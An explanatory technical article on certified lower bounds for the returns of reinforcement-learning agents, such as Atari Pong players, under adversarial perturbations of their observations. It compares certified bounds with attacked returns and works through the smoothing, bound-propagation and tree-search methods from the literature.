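# The gap between certified reward bounds and returns under attack in reinforcement learning

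## What is compared when a certified bound is set beside an attacked return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, which may be zero or negative. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Most current agents store their policy in a neural network, and small, carefully chosen changes to a neural network's input can completely alter its output. An agent that normally performs well can therefore do badly if an attacker tampers with its observations.

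Researchers have two ways to estimate how far an attacker can lower an agent's return. They can attack the agent and record the return it still collects, called the attacked return. Or they can prove that the return stays above some value, called the certified bound, whatever an attacker does within a stated limit. The true worst-case return lies between these two values, which can be far apart.

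### An agent that plays Pong

Pong is a video game version of table tennis in which each player moves a paddle up and down and concedes a point by missing the ball. A full game ends when one side has 21 points, so if the agent's reward is +1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost, its return lies between −21 and +21. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) mostly uses a shorter variant that stops after one point, with a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An episode of this variant takes around 100 steps. The agent receives each frame as a grid of 84 × 84 grey pixels, or 7,056 numbers.

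In general, the return is the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For Pong, the certification papers set γ to 1, so the return is the score. The horizon H is the number of steps they count.

Many of these agents choose their moves by action values. The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a given state is the largest return the agent can expect after taking that action there. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q-value of the best action in the next state. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained to approximately satisfy this equation. It takes in the last few frames, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, and outputs one estimated Q-value per action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate,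 which makes its policy "greedy". The estimates for "up" and "down" may differ widely when the ball is close to the paddle, but the choice of action hardly matters when the ball is flying away.

### Attacks on what the agent sees

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formally models an attacker who slightly alters the screen image before it reaches the agent. When the game is in state s, the attacker shows the agent a different state ν(s) from a set of permitted alternatives. The agent acts on ν(s), but the game continues from s. In Pong, the ball stays where it was, and the attacker can do harm only by tricking the agent into a bad move. Other work in robust reinforcement learning lets the attacker change the physics of the environment, such as the mass of an object, or act in the game as an opponent.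 Those attacks change the true state, so a certificate against altered observations does not cover them.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested agents on four Atari games using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes how the network's output responds to each pixel and then shifts all pixels at once in the harmful direction. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the agent's score by half or more, although the altered frames were indistinguishable from the originals after conversion to ordinary 8-bit images. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reports that FGSM changes were orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on Pong. An agent's performance under ordinary sensor noise is therefore a poor guide to its performance under attack.

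Any proof needs a limit on the size of the change, and the limit needs a norm, a way to measure size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so a limit on it allows either a big change to a few pixels or a small change to many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could move one pixel through its whole range of 255 grey levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The conversion between the two norms depends on the size of the image. Shifting every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by one grey level is a change of about 0.004 in ℓ∞ and 0.33 in ℓ2. On a 210 × 160 colour frame, the same one-level shift has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.25.

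The limit can also apply over different stretches of time. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a framework for certifying DQN agents, uses a per-step budget ε, which lets the attacker change every observation by up to ε but not carry unused budget over to later steps. Kumar and colleagues use an episode budget B, which caps the combined ℓ2 norm of all changes in the episode, so their attacker can keep budget for later steps. In Pong, it would leave the frames unchanged while the ball is far away and use the whole budget when the ball nears the paddle.

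An attacker who uses the full ε at each of H steps produces a combined change of ε√H, which is 1.0 when ε = 0.1 and H = 100. A bound that holds for an episode budget of 1.0 therefore also holds for a per-step budget of 0.1 over 100 steps. The converse is false, because a per-step bound does not cover an attacker who puts the whole 1.0 into one frame.

The comparison also depends on what the attacker knows and which frames it can change. An adaptive attacker chooses each change after seeing what has happened, including the agent's earlier moves. Because a DQN takes several frames as input at once, the threat model must specify whether the attacker can change old ones. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter each frame only once, when it arrives, and the agent keeps the altered version for as long as it uses that frame.

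### Smoothing

Most of these certificates rest on randomized smoothing, a method from image classification. Lecuyer and co-workers introduced it as a provable defence, and Cohen and colleagues worked out its exact guarantee for Gaussian noise. The method can use any classifier. It runs the classifier on many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise on every pixel, and reports the class that wins the most votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, then the winner stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm below (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, this certified radius is about 0.64. Because the noise is much larger than the attack, the noisy copies of the original and attacked images are distributed almost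 alike, so the vote cannot change much. The noise also lowers accuracy. On the ImageNet photo benchmark, accuracy without any attack was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

There are two ways to apply this to an agent. A noise-averaged policy makes many noisy copies of the current frame (10,000 in the experiments of Wu and colleagues), averages the Q-values across them and takes the action with the highest average. Apart from sampling error, the same frame always leads to the same action. A noise-sampled policy, the kind Kumar and colleagues use, makes one noisy copy and acts on it, so the same frame can lead to different actions and the return varies between episodes even without an attack. There are proofs for both kinds of policy, some directly about the return and some that rely on guarantees about single actions.

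The choice affects attacks as well as proofs. An attacker may make a bad move look best on average, but an agent that acts on a single draw of the noise may still make the good move. Kumar and colleagues name this as one likely reason their attack on smoothed agents did poorly.

### Three returns in a fixed order

For a given agent and budget there is some lowest return that an attacker can force, the true worst-case return. Every attack the budget permits leaves the agent with at least this much. A valid certified bound cannot exceed it. Hence:

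certified bound ≤ true worst-case return ≤ attacked return

In principle, one can compute the middle term. Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy, a per-step limit and an attacker who reacts only to the current state, an iterative calculation converges to the value under the strongest attack. At each state, it picks the permitted false observation that leads to the lowest expected return from there on. In their three-state toy environment, a policy that is optimal without an attacker gets a return of zero when the attacker mixes up the observations, while the return of a random policy doesn't fall. For Pong, the calculation would have to cover every state of the game and every permitted alteration of 7,056 pixels. This is computationally infeasible, so researchers work with the two outer numbers.

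The certified bound and the attacked return both have sampling error. Kumar and colleagues compute their bounds from 10,000 episodes, with 95% confidence, and average their attacked returns on Pong over 1,000 episodes. If the two values are close, an attacked return could fall slightly below a correct bound by chance.

The attacked return also depends heavily on which attack is used. *PGN* (2023) lists results for a Pong agent that scores a perfect 21 when it is not attacked. Its score fell to −17.5 under the CW attack, which searches for the smallest change that succeeds, and to −21 under both FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step many times. Part of this difference may arise because CW altered the images much less than the other two. Still, a researcher who had tried only CW would have overestimated the worst-case return by 3.5 points for any budget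 large enough to permit the other attacks. Since −21 is the lowest possible score in Pong, the return under those two attacks must equal the true worst case. A proof that the agent will score at least −21 is vacuous, because the rules of the game already guarantee it.

### Two kinds of slack

The measured gap is the attacked return minus the certified bound. The true worst-case return lies between them and divides the gap into two parts. The part below it, certificate slack, comes from a proof that is looser than it could be. The part above it, attack slack, comes from using an attack that is weaker than the best one possible.

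Consider two agents with invented numbers, playing one-point Pong, where the mean return is the share of games won.

| | Certified bound | True worst case | Attacked return | Certificate slack | Attack slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile agent | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Sturdy agent | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Both agents have a certified bound of 0.40 and a return under attack of 0.90, a gap of 0.50. A capable attacker would beat the fragile agent in more than half its games, and that agent's certified bound is close to its true worst-case return. The sturdy agent's worst-case return is only slightly below 0.90, and its bound is far below it. A reader can't tell the two agents apart from the published numbers.

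New evidence can limit how much of the gap comes from a loose certificate and how much from a weak attack. Suppose an agent has a certified bound of 0.40 and a return of 0.90 under attack. If a stronger attack lowered the return to 0.60, the true worst case could be at most 0.60, so the certificate would be at most 0.20 below it. If a better proof instead raised the bound to 0.80, the original attack's return would be at most 0.10 above the true worst case. A stronger attack that fails to lower the return is less conclusive, because a later one may succeed. The gap is fully explained only when it is zero, because the bound and the attacked return then both equal the true worst case.

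Kumar and colleagues attacked their own smoothed agents and found them far more robust than the certificate guaranteed, but they write that they cannot tell whether the cause is a loose certificate or a weak attack. Wu and colleagues found a sizeable gap between the certified bound and the attacked return for some agents in Highway, a driving simulation, and leave open whether better attacks or tighter bounds would close it.

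### When the comparison is fair

The comparison assumes that the certified bound and the attacked return describe the same agent, with the same smoothing. A trained network smoothed with σ = 0.01 is a different agent from the same network smoothed with σ = 0.05, and the two have different worst cases. The same is true of the noise-averaged and noise-sampled forms of a network.

The attack has to stay within the limits for which the bound holds, in norm, in size and in what the attacker may know. An attack of 0.1 on each of 100 frames exceeds an episode budget of 0.1 tenfold, so if the agent then scores below its bound, the proof is still correct. It is easier to overlook the opposite mismatch, in which the attacker uses much less than the certificate permits. The three returns then stay in the same order, but the gap looks larger than it needs to, and part of the attack slack is just unused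 budget. The attacker's knowledge matters too, and Wu and colleagues caution that their bounds for noise-sampled policies do not apply to adaptive attackers.

The bound and the attacked return must also have the same horizon and start state. Wu and colleagues compute one of their bounds over 200 steps of Pong. In the stretch of play that they illustrate, a point takes about 80 steps, so 200 steps contain two or three points and the bound cannot be compared with the score of a 21-point game. That bound also applies only to the starting position from which they computed it. They ran their attack from the same position, as a fair comparison requires. An average return over many starting positions could be above or below the bound.

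The last item is the statistic, where a mismatch can put a correct lower bound above the attacked return. Suppose an agent plays 100 one-point games under attack and wins 95. Its mean return is 0.95, its median is 1 and its minimum is 0. A correct lower bound on the median could be 1, which is above the attacked mean. A correct lower bound on the minimum cannot exceed the mean, but even the tightest one would be 0, and the gap of 0.95 would come entirely from the choice of statistic, not from looseness in the bound. Wu and colleagues certify the mean, a percentile and the minimum separately.

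Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, add a fourth quantity, the exponential utility (1/β) log E[exp(βX)], where X is the return and β is negative. When β is close to zero, this is roughly the mean minus a penalty for variance. It never exceeds the mean, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the mean, but looser by the size of the penalty.

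### Comparing a smoothed agent with an undefended one

Some published comparisons deliberately break the rule that both numbers must come from the same agent. Kumar and colleagues compared the certified bound of a smoothed agent with the attacked return of an undefended one. The bound was higher on one-point Pong and on Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Because the numbers belong to different agents, this comparison cannot measure slack, but it can rank the agents. The smoothed agent's true worst case is at least its certified bound, and the undefended agent's true worst case is at most its attacked return. If the bound is higher than the attacked return, smoothing has improved the worst case at that budget, even if the bound is loose and the attack is weak.

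If the certified bound is lower than the attacked return, the comparison does not show whether the smoothed agent is safer. This happened in the full 21-point game. Kumar and colleagues call a bound "non-vacuous" only if it is higher than the attacked return, which is a stricter test than exceeding the lowest possible score.

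## How do guarantees about single observations become a bound on the return?

An agent's return depends on hundreds of actions, and each action affects which observations come next. Several methods therefore start with per-state certificates, each a guarantee about one observation. Usually the guarantee is that the agent will take the same action whatever permitted change the attacker makes to that observation. Turning these certificates into a bound on the return is easy if they cover every step of the episode, but otherwise requires a lot of computation.

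### The certified radius of an action

Wu and colleagues certify the actions of a noise-averaged policy with an algorithm they name CROP-LoAct. Let Q̃(s, a) be the average Q-value of action a over noisy copies of observation s, with noise level σ. If all Q-values lie between V_min and V_max, then the rescaled average

q(s, a) = (Q̃(s, a) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

lies between 0 and 1.

An attacker who moves the observation by an ℓ2 distance d also moves every noisy copy of it by d. For a given starting value of q, this lowers q the most when the network outputs V_max on one side of a flat boundary and V_min on the other, and the attacker pushes straight toward the V_min side. In that case q falls from Φ(z) to Φ(z − d/σ), so for any network, a change of size d moves σΦ⁻¹(q) by at most d, up or down.

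Now let q₁ belong to the best action and q₂ to the runner-up. The attacker can lower σΦ⁻¹(q₁) by d and raise σΦ⁻¹(q₂) by d. The runner-up cannot catch up until 2d equals the original distance between the two, so the action stays the same for every change smaller than

r = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

This is the formula of Cohen and colleagues with rescaled Q-values in place of vote shares. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1 by definition, but the range of a Q-network's outputs is unknown in advance. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate V_min and V_max from sample trajectories and clip every output to that range. The proof applies to the clipped network, and the agent uses this same clipped network to choose actions, so the certificate holds even if the estimates are bad.

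The other problem is that the agent never knows the exact average, only the average over m noisy copies. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a sample average is likely to be from the true one. With an accepted error probability α, the margin is

Δ = (V_max − V_min) √(ln(1/α) / 2m).

CROP-LoAct subtracts Δ from the highest Q-value and adds Δ to the second-highest before it computes r. If the two values differ by less than 2Δ, the step gets no certificate, but the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

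Suppose the two averages are 6.0 and 5.8, with 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.05. If the range is [0, 10], Δ is 0.122, and certification fails because 2Δ (0.245) is larger than the 0.2 difference between the averages, even though the action may be stable. About 15,000 copies would give a positive radius. If the range is [4, 8] instead, Δ shrinks to 0.049, the corrected values of q₁ and q₂ are 0.488 and 0.462, and the radius is about 0.03σ. With exact averages it would be about 0.06σ, so sampling error roughly halves it. Wu and colleagues recommend a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 for Pong. At σ = 0.03, the radius is about 0.001, which is equivalent to changing a single pixel by a quarter of one grey level.

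More noise does not always increase the radius. A larger σ increases it directly, but also obscures the frame and narrows the gap between the Q-values of different actions. In the Atari game Freeway, two agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained to resist attacks kept their clean return even at σ = 4.0, and their radii grew beyond 2.0. The radius of an ordinarily trained agent stayed small at every noise level.

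In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that the radius is small while the ball moves towards the opponent, grows as the ball comes back and drops sharply once the point is over. The certificates are thus weakest when the choice of action matters least. This is a problem for any bound on the return derived from guarantees about actions, because the radius depends only on whether the action can change, not on how much the change would reduce the return.

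### Certifying an action without noise

Bound propagation can certify an action without using noise. It starts from all the observations the attacker could produce and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. The simplest version uses intervals. If a neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If x₁ and x₂ are copies of the same number, the output is always 0, but the calculated range is still −0.2 to 0.2 because intervals don't record how the inputs are related. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. Tighter versions enclose each neuron's response between two straight lines, which preserves much of the relationship between inputs but takes more computation.

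Zhang and colleagues combine both versions, which takes a few times as long as running the network. At each state s, they take the agent's preferred action a* and, for every alternative a, compute an upper limit on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) over all permitted observations ŝ. If no limit is above zero, a* remains the best action for every permitted observation. The certificate requires no sampling and has no probability of error, and the agent acts on the observation without added noise.

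For most networks the limits are too wide to certify anything, so Zhang and colleagues train the network to narrow them. Their method for DQN agents, SA-DQN, adds a penalty whenever an attack within the budget could make an alternative action score higher than the preferred one, or come too close to it. One variant uses PGD to search for such an attack. The other penalizes the upper limits, so that training directly improves the certificate. The results below are for a per-step ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, which allows a change of up to one grey level in each pixel. BankHeist and RoadRunner are also Atari games.

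| Game | Penalty based on | Clean return | Return under 10-step PGD | Share of actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| Pong | upper limits | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | PGD | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% |
| Freeway | upper limits | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | PGD | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% |
| BankHeist | upper limits | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | PGD | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0% |
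| RoadRunner | upper limits | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

The last column is the action certification rate, the proportion of actions during play that no attack within the budget can change.

### When the certificates cover every step

In a deterministic game, an attack cannot change the return if the certification rate is 100%. The attacker cannot change the first action, so the game reaches the same second state as without an attack. The same holds at every later step, so the attacked episode is identical to the clean one. The certified bound, the true worst-case return and the clean return are therefore equal, with no slack of either kind. The same argument works for a noise-averaged policy if the smallest radius on the trajectory is larger than ε, apart from a small probability of sampling error.

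In Pong, the certificates cover every action of the SA-DQN agent trained on upper bounds, so its certified return is 21 in the tested episodes. The agent trained with PGD also scored 21 under attack, but the certificates cover none of its actions. Its certified bound is therefore the vacuous −21, and the measured gap is 42 points, the largest that Pong allows. The attack results don't favour either agent, and the gap alone does not show whether PGD missed a weakness or the network is merely hard to analyse. In Freeway, certification came with a lower clean return, 30.0 instead of 33.9.

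A single missing certificate can greatly weaken the bound. Suppose an episode has 200 steps and only step 50 lacks a certificate. The attacker may be able to change the action at that step and lead the agent into states that the clean episode never visits. The certificates for steps 51 to 200 are still correct, but they apply to states that the agent may no longer reach, so only the rewards from the first 49 steps are certain. High certification rates are therefore less useful than they look. If each step independently had a 99% chance of a certificate, all 200 steps would have one in only 13% of episodes.

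In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues consider bounding the return by trying every action that the certificates cannot rule out and playing each resulting game to its end. With n uncertified states and m possible actions at each, this takes mⁿ trajectories. (The appendix prints nᵐ.) A certification rate of 98.4%, as in BankHeist, would leave 16 uncertified steps in an episode of 1,000, which means 65,536 trajectories if each step has two possible actions. At RoadRunner's rate of 47.5%, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁵⁸. These counts are too low, because they include only the uncertified steps of the clean trajectory and every new branch adds its own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that certifying the return is infeasible for most tasks.

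The problem is even harder for agents with continuous actions, such as robot controllers, because almost any change to the observation changes the action slightly. No certificate can guarantee that the action stays the same, so Zhang and colleagues instead compute an upper limit on how far it can move. Turning this limit into a bound on the return would also require knowing how a slightly different push on a joint affects the robot's later states and rewards. They leave this problem open but note that a solution may be feasible for very simple systems such as an inverted pendulum.

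### Searching the trajectories that an attacker can reach

Wu and colleagues apply the search over all possible actions to noise-averaged policies. Their algorithm, CROP-LoRE, requires a deterministic game that can be reset to an earlier state, so that the algorithm can try a different action from there. It requires no other description of the game's rules.

The search begins by extending the certified radius from the runner-up to all other actions. For the action ranked k + 1, the radius is

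r_k = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q_{k+1})].

An attacker with per-step budget ε can force the agent to take alternative action k only if that action's radius, r_k, is at most ε. For example, if three alternatives have radii of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 and the budget is 0.10, the agent may take its preferred action or either of the first two alternatives, but not the third.

CROP-LoRE then builds a tree in which each node is a state of the game and each branch is a possible action:

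1. It sets ε to zero and plays the clean trajectory. The clean return is the initial bound.
2. At each state along the way, it puts every action that is not yet possible into a priority queue, a list sorted by radius. Each entry records the state, the action, its radius and the reward collected so far.
3. It takes the entry with the smallest radius. This radius is the next critical value of ε, because no new action becomes possible at any budget below it.
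4. It returns to the recorded state, takes the new action and plays on from there, following every action that is possible at the new ε and adding the others to the queue.
5. It lowers the bound if any of the new trajectories has a lower return, and goes back to step 3 until the queue is empty or ε reaches a preset maximum.

In an invented three-step game with two actions, the agent's preferred action earns 1 point per step and the alternative earns nothing. On the clean trajectory, the radii are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30. If the attacker changes the second action, the agent reaches a new state where its radius is 0.25.

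| ε | Change that becomes possible | Lowest return on the new trajectories | Bound from this ε on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 | 3 |
| 0.10 | second action | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | third action, if the second has also changed | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | third action on the clean trajectory | not searched | 1 |
| 0.40 | first action | 0 | 0 |

The search produces a series of bounds, each valid up to the next critical value. At ε = 0.30 it skips the new branch, because the agent has already collected 2 points before reaching it and the lowest known return is 1. This pruning is only correct if rewards are never negative, since otherwise a later loss could bring the total below 1. Pong does have negative rewards, so Wu and colleagues changed the scoring to make a lost ball worth 0 instead of −1. In their appendix they attribute this change to Freeway, apparently by mistake, since Freeway has no ball.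 They also store results for states that the search reaches by more than one route.

CROP-LoRE's bound holds against adaptive attackers because a certified radius covers every change of a given size, however the attacker chose it. If the radii were exact, the bound would be exact too. An attacker with a per-step budget can choose freely among the possible actions at every state, so the lowest return in the tree would be the true worst case for that starting state and number of steps. Apart from sampling errors in the agent's own averages, all the certificate slack comes from actions that the search treats as possible although no permitted change produces them. The search includes these actions because the radius formula allows for the most fragile network that fits the averages, and the sampling margin shrinks the radius further. Including one such action may leave the bound unchanged, or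 may lower it greatly by adding a branch in which the agent loses all its reward.

Computing time is the method's main limitation. Averaging over 10,000 noisy copies took Wu and colleagues between 2 and 9 seconds per state, and in the worst case the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps. If two actions were possible at each of 20 successive steps, the tree would contain about a million states, and smoothing them all would take at least 24 days. Pruning and stored results kept the actual runs to between a few hours and five days, with episodes cut to 200 steps in the Atari games and to 10 in Cartpole and Highway. To shorten the search further, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the ball's flight across the screen in Pong as one step. The search could also start with a low return found by an ordinary attack, which would allow it to prune more branches.

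The best noise level σ depends on the attack budget ε. For one SA-DQN agent in Freeway, the certified return at ε = 0.001 was 3 with σ = 0.005 but only 1 with large σ. Large budgets need more noise, but too much still lowers the bound. At ε = 1.2, an agent trained with another defence, RADIAL-RL, had a certified return of 2 with σ = 0.75 and 1 with σ = 1.0. In Pong, CROP-LoRE gave bounds above zero only for small σ and a narrow range of small budgets.

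### Following a single bad trajectory

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Weng and Daniel, 2020) introduced RADIAL-RL, which, like SA-DQN, uses bounds on the network's outputs during training. The paper also proposed evaluating the trained agent by its greedy worst-case reward. The time needed to compute this measure grows only linearly with episode length.

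That speed rules out searching the tree. A greedy procedure takes the option that looks worst at each step and does not go back to the others. Suppose one action loses 1 point immediately and another loses nothing now but 3 points later. If the Q-values do not reflect the later loss, the greedy procedure picks the immediate loss and reports a return 2 points above the worst case.

The result can also be lower than any attacker could achieve, because the procedure may select an action that the bounds failed to rule out but that no attack can cause. The greedy worst-case reward can therefore be above or below the true worst case, so it is neither a certified bound nor a return under attack. It is a useful heuristic for comparing agents, but subtracting a certified bound from it would not give the measured gap.

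### Lower bounds on Q-values

Bounding Q-values seems to avoid the need for the tree. A Q-value estimates all future reward, so a guaranteed lower bound on it looks like a guaranteed lower bound on the return. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) computes such bounds. Its method, CARRL, changes only how a trained agent selects actions. Because the observation may be false, CARRL uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all possible true states within a distance ε of the observation. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

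Suppose action A has a Q-value of 10 at the observed position, but its value could be as low as 2 at nearby positions. Action B has a Q-value of 7 at the observed position and at least 5 nearby. An ordinary DQN agent takes A because it has the higher value at the observed position, while an agent with CARRL takes B because its worst-case value is higher. In Cartpole, where the maximum return is 200, random noise on the observations reduced an ordinary agent's return from 199 to 141. With CARRL, the return was 180 under the same noise. The network had two layers of four neurons. According to Wu and colleagues, CARRL suits only tasks with few inputs, because its bounds become too loose for images. The later paper on CARRL, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), leaves the extension to continuous actions open.

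The 180 is a return measured under random noise, and CARRL does not certify it. CARRL's lower bounds on Q-values do not guarantee any return, because they bound only the network's output, which may be wrong about the game. A network that outputs 0.9 for every action in every state has a certified lower bound of 0.9, even if the agent loses every game. Even a perfectly accurate Q-value would not bound the return under a sustained attack, because it assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next step on, and the agent would face false observations at those steps too.

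Closing this hole would require a proof that the network's estimates are close to the true values. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) gives such a proof for a different task, computing the states from which a system with known dynamics can reach a given region despite disturbances. It shows that the learned value V_θ(t, x) differs from the true value by at most ε₁ + ε₂(T − t), where ε₁ limits the error at the final time T and ε₂ limits how far the network violates the equation that the true value must satisfy. (Neither symbol refers to the attacker's budget.) The permitted error grows with the time remaining because small violations add up.

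The same idea could in principle apply to attacks on observations. The check would use the equation for the strongest attacker, whose solution is the true worst-case value. If a network violated this equation by at most e at every state, its estimate would be within e/(1 − γ) of that value. With γ = 0.99, a violation of 0.01 per step would allow an error of up to 1 in the estimate. The check would have to cover every state and would need a description of the game that a verifier can analyse, not just a simulator. In a September 2026 review of earlier work, Li and colleagues describe interval bounds as a way to certify Q-values, and attribute bounds on the return to smoothing and to a method that limits how much the distribution of trajectories can change.

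### Bounding the loss by the change in action probabilities

The action certificates above make no distinction between an action that becomes slightly less likely and one that the attacker can replace at will. For policies that choose at random, Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that uses this difference. Total variation distance measures how far two sets of action probabilities differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0.1 if the probability of "up" falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and that of "down" rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Let D be the largest distance that a permitted change can cause at any state, and let R be the largest absolute reward in a single step. The theorem states that the strongest attack lowers the expected discounted return by at most

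2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D.

The proof adapts a result for comparing any two policies from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). Here, the two are the agent's normal policy and the policy that results when the attacker supplies the observations.

The constant is slightly too small, as a two-state game shows. In the good state, the first action earns +1 and stays there. The second earns −1 and leads to the bad state, where every later step earns −1. With γ = 0.5, an agent that always takes the first action has a discounted return of 2. Suppose showing it the bad state makes it take the second action with probability 0.01, so D = 0.01. Its return falls to 1.921, a loss of 0.079, which exceeds the stated limit of 6 × 0.01 = 0.060.

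The error comes from the first term of the proof, which lacks a division by 1 − γ. With the division restored, the two terms combine into

2/(1 − γ)² · R · D,

which gives a limit of 0.080 in the example. This version has a simple interpretation. A changed action can cost at most 2R/(1 − γ), the difference between the best and the worst possible discounted return. The attacker gets to influence the action at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). The limit is the product of these two quantities and D.

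At γ = 0.99, a common choice in deep reinforcement learning, the corrected constant is 20,000 times R and the original one 19,802 times R. Since the discounted return lies between −100R and 100R, no attack can reduce it by more than 200R. With either constant, the theorem is therefore vacuous once D exceeds about 0.01, which means an attacker can shift the action probabilities by more than about one percentage point. For a greedy policy, D is 0 if all actions are certified and 1 otherwise, so the theorem adds nothing to the action certificates. Zhang and colleagues use it to justify the penalty in their training method, not to calculate certified returns.

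A better proof of the same theorem would not tighten the bound much, because the bound must hold for every game, including the two-state game. In that game, with γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the attacker reduces the return from 100 to about −0.5, since an agent with a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake at each step will soon make one. In Pong, a bad move loses at most one point, and often none. The theorem does not take this into account, because D and R are the only facts about the agent and the game that enter it.

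The same argument applies to games without discounting. In one-point Pong, a changed action can lower the return by at most 1, so the loss over 100 steps is at most 100 × D. This bound is also vacuous once D reaches 0.01, because 1 is the whole return. For a noise-sampled policy, D has a known limit. Changing the observation by d shifts the Gaussian noise by d, which changes the action probabilities by at most 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. To keep this limit below 0.01, d has to stay below 0.025σ. With σ = 0.05, this allows a change of about a third of one grey level to a single pixel in each frame.

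## How can the return of a whole episode be certified directly?

Bounding the possible loss at each step and adding up the results greatly overstates the harm an attacker can do to a noise-sampled policy. In one-point Pong, such a sum guarantees nothing once an attacker can change each of 100 frames by 0.025σ. Their combined ℓ2 norm is only 0.25σ, and a change of that size is hard to detect under noise of standard deviation σ in every frame. If the agent wins 95% of its games without an attacker, a theorem by Kumar and colleagues guarantees that it wins at least 92% under any such attack. The theorem covers the whole episode without requiring a guarantee about any single action.

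### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues use the term "policy smoothing" for running an agent as a noise-sampled policy. They also add the noise during training. Playing takes almost no extra computation because each frame needs only one noisy copy.

To certify the agent, they let it play 10,000 episodes with noise but no attacker and count how often some outcome occurs. The outcome can be any yes-or-no property of the full episode, such as winning the point or scoring at least 10. An episode of one-point Pong took less than half a second, so certification takes little more than an hour, less than CROP-LoRE's tree search needed.

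The remaining task is to bound how far an attacker can lower the probability of the outcome. Let nᵢ be the noise at step i and dᵢ the attacker's change to the observation at that step. The policy then receives the true observation plus the offset xᵢ = nᵢ + dᵢ, and the episode budget requires |d₁|² + |d₂|² + … ≤ B².

If the attacker had to fix all its changes before the episode, the proof from image classification would be enough. One could join all the frames into a single input, which for 100 frames of Pong has 705,600 numbers. Without an attacker, the offsets form a round Gaussian cloud centred at zero. The attack shifts the centre by at most B and leaves the cloud's shape unchanged. Cohen and colleagues compared two such clouds, and their result limits how far the probability of any outcome can fall.

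### An attacker that reacts to the noise

A real attacker can watch the agent's actions. These actions depend on the noisy frames, so they reveal something about the noise, and the attacker can use that information to choose its next change.

Consider a hypothetical game with two steps. At each step the agent observes a number whose true value is 0, adds noise with σ = 1, and moves left if the result is negative and right if it is positive. It wins if its two moves differ, which happens 50% of the time. Now suppose an attacker has an episode budget of 1. If it must choose both perturbations in advance, its best plan is to push each number by 0.71 in the same direction, which lowers the agent's chance of winning to 36%. An adaptive attacker can lower it to 16% by leaving the first number alone, seeing which way the agent moves, and pushing the second number by 1 in that direction.

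The attacker has moved half of the cloud of offsets up and the other half down, so the cloud is no longer round but its centre is still at zero. A proof based only on the distance between the two centres would imply that the attack does nothing. Kumar and colleagues give a similar two-step example to show that the guarantee for image classifiers does not carry over to an agent that simply adds noise to its observations.

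### Moving the whole budget into one pixel

Their own proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. For a given attack, the lemma identifies an outcome with the lowest probability under attack among all outcomes that have probability p or more without an attacker. This outcome is a set of possible episode records, each containing all the states, actions and offsets of an episode. Each record has a ratio, which is its probability density under attack divided by its density without one. The set contains the records with the lowest ratios, added until their total probability without an attacker is p.

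The game itself drops out of the ratio. Given the same past offsets, it continues in the same way with the same probability, whether or not an attacker contributed to them. These factors cancel, which leaves only the densities of the noise:

ratio = exp[ Σᵢ (2xᵢ·dᵢ − |dᵢ|²) / 2σ² ].

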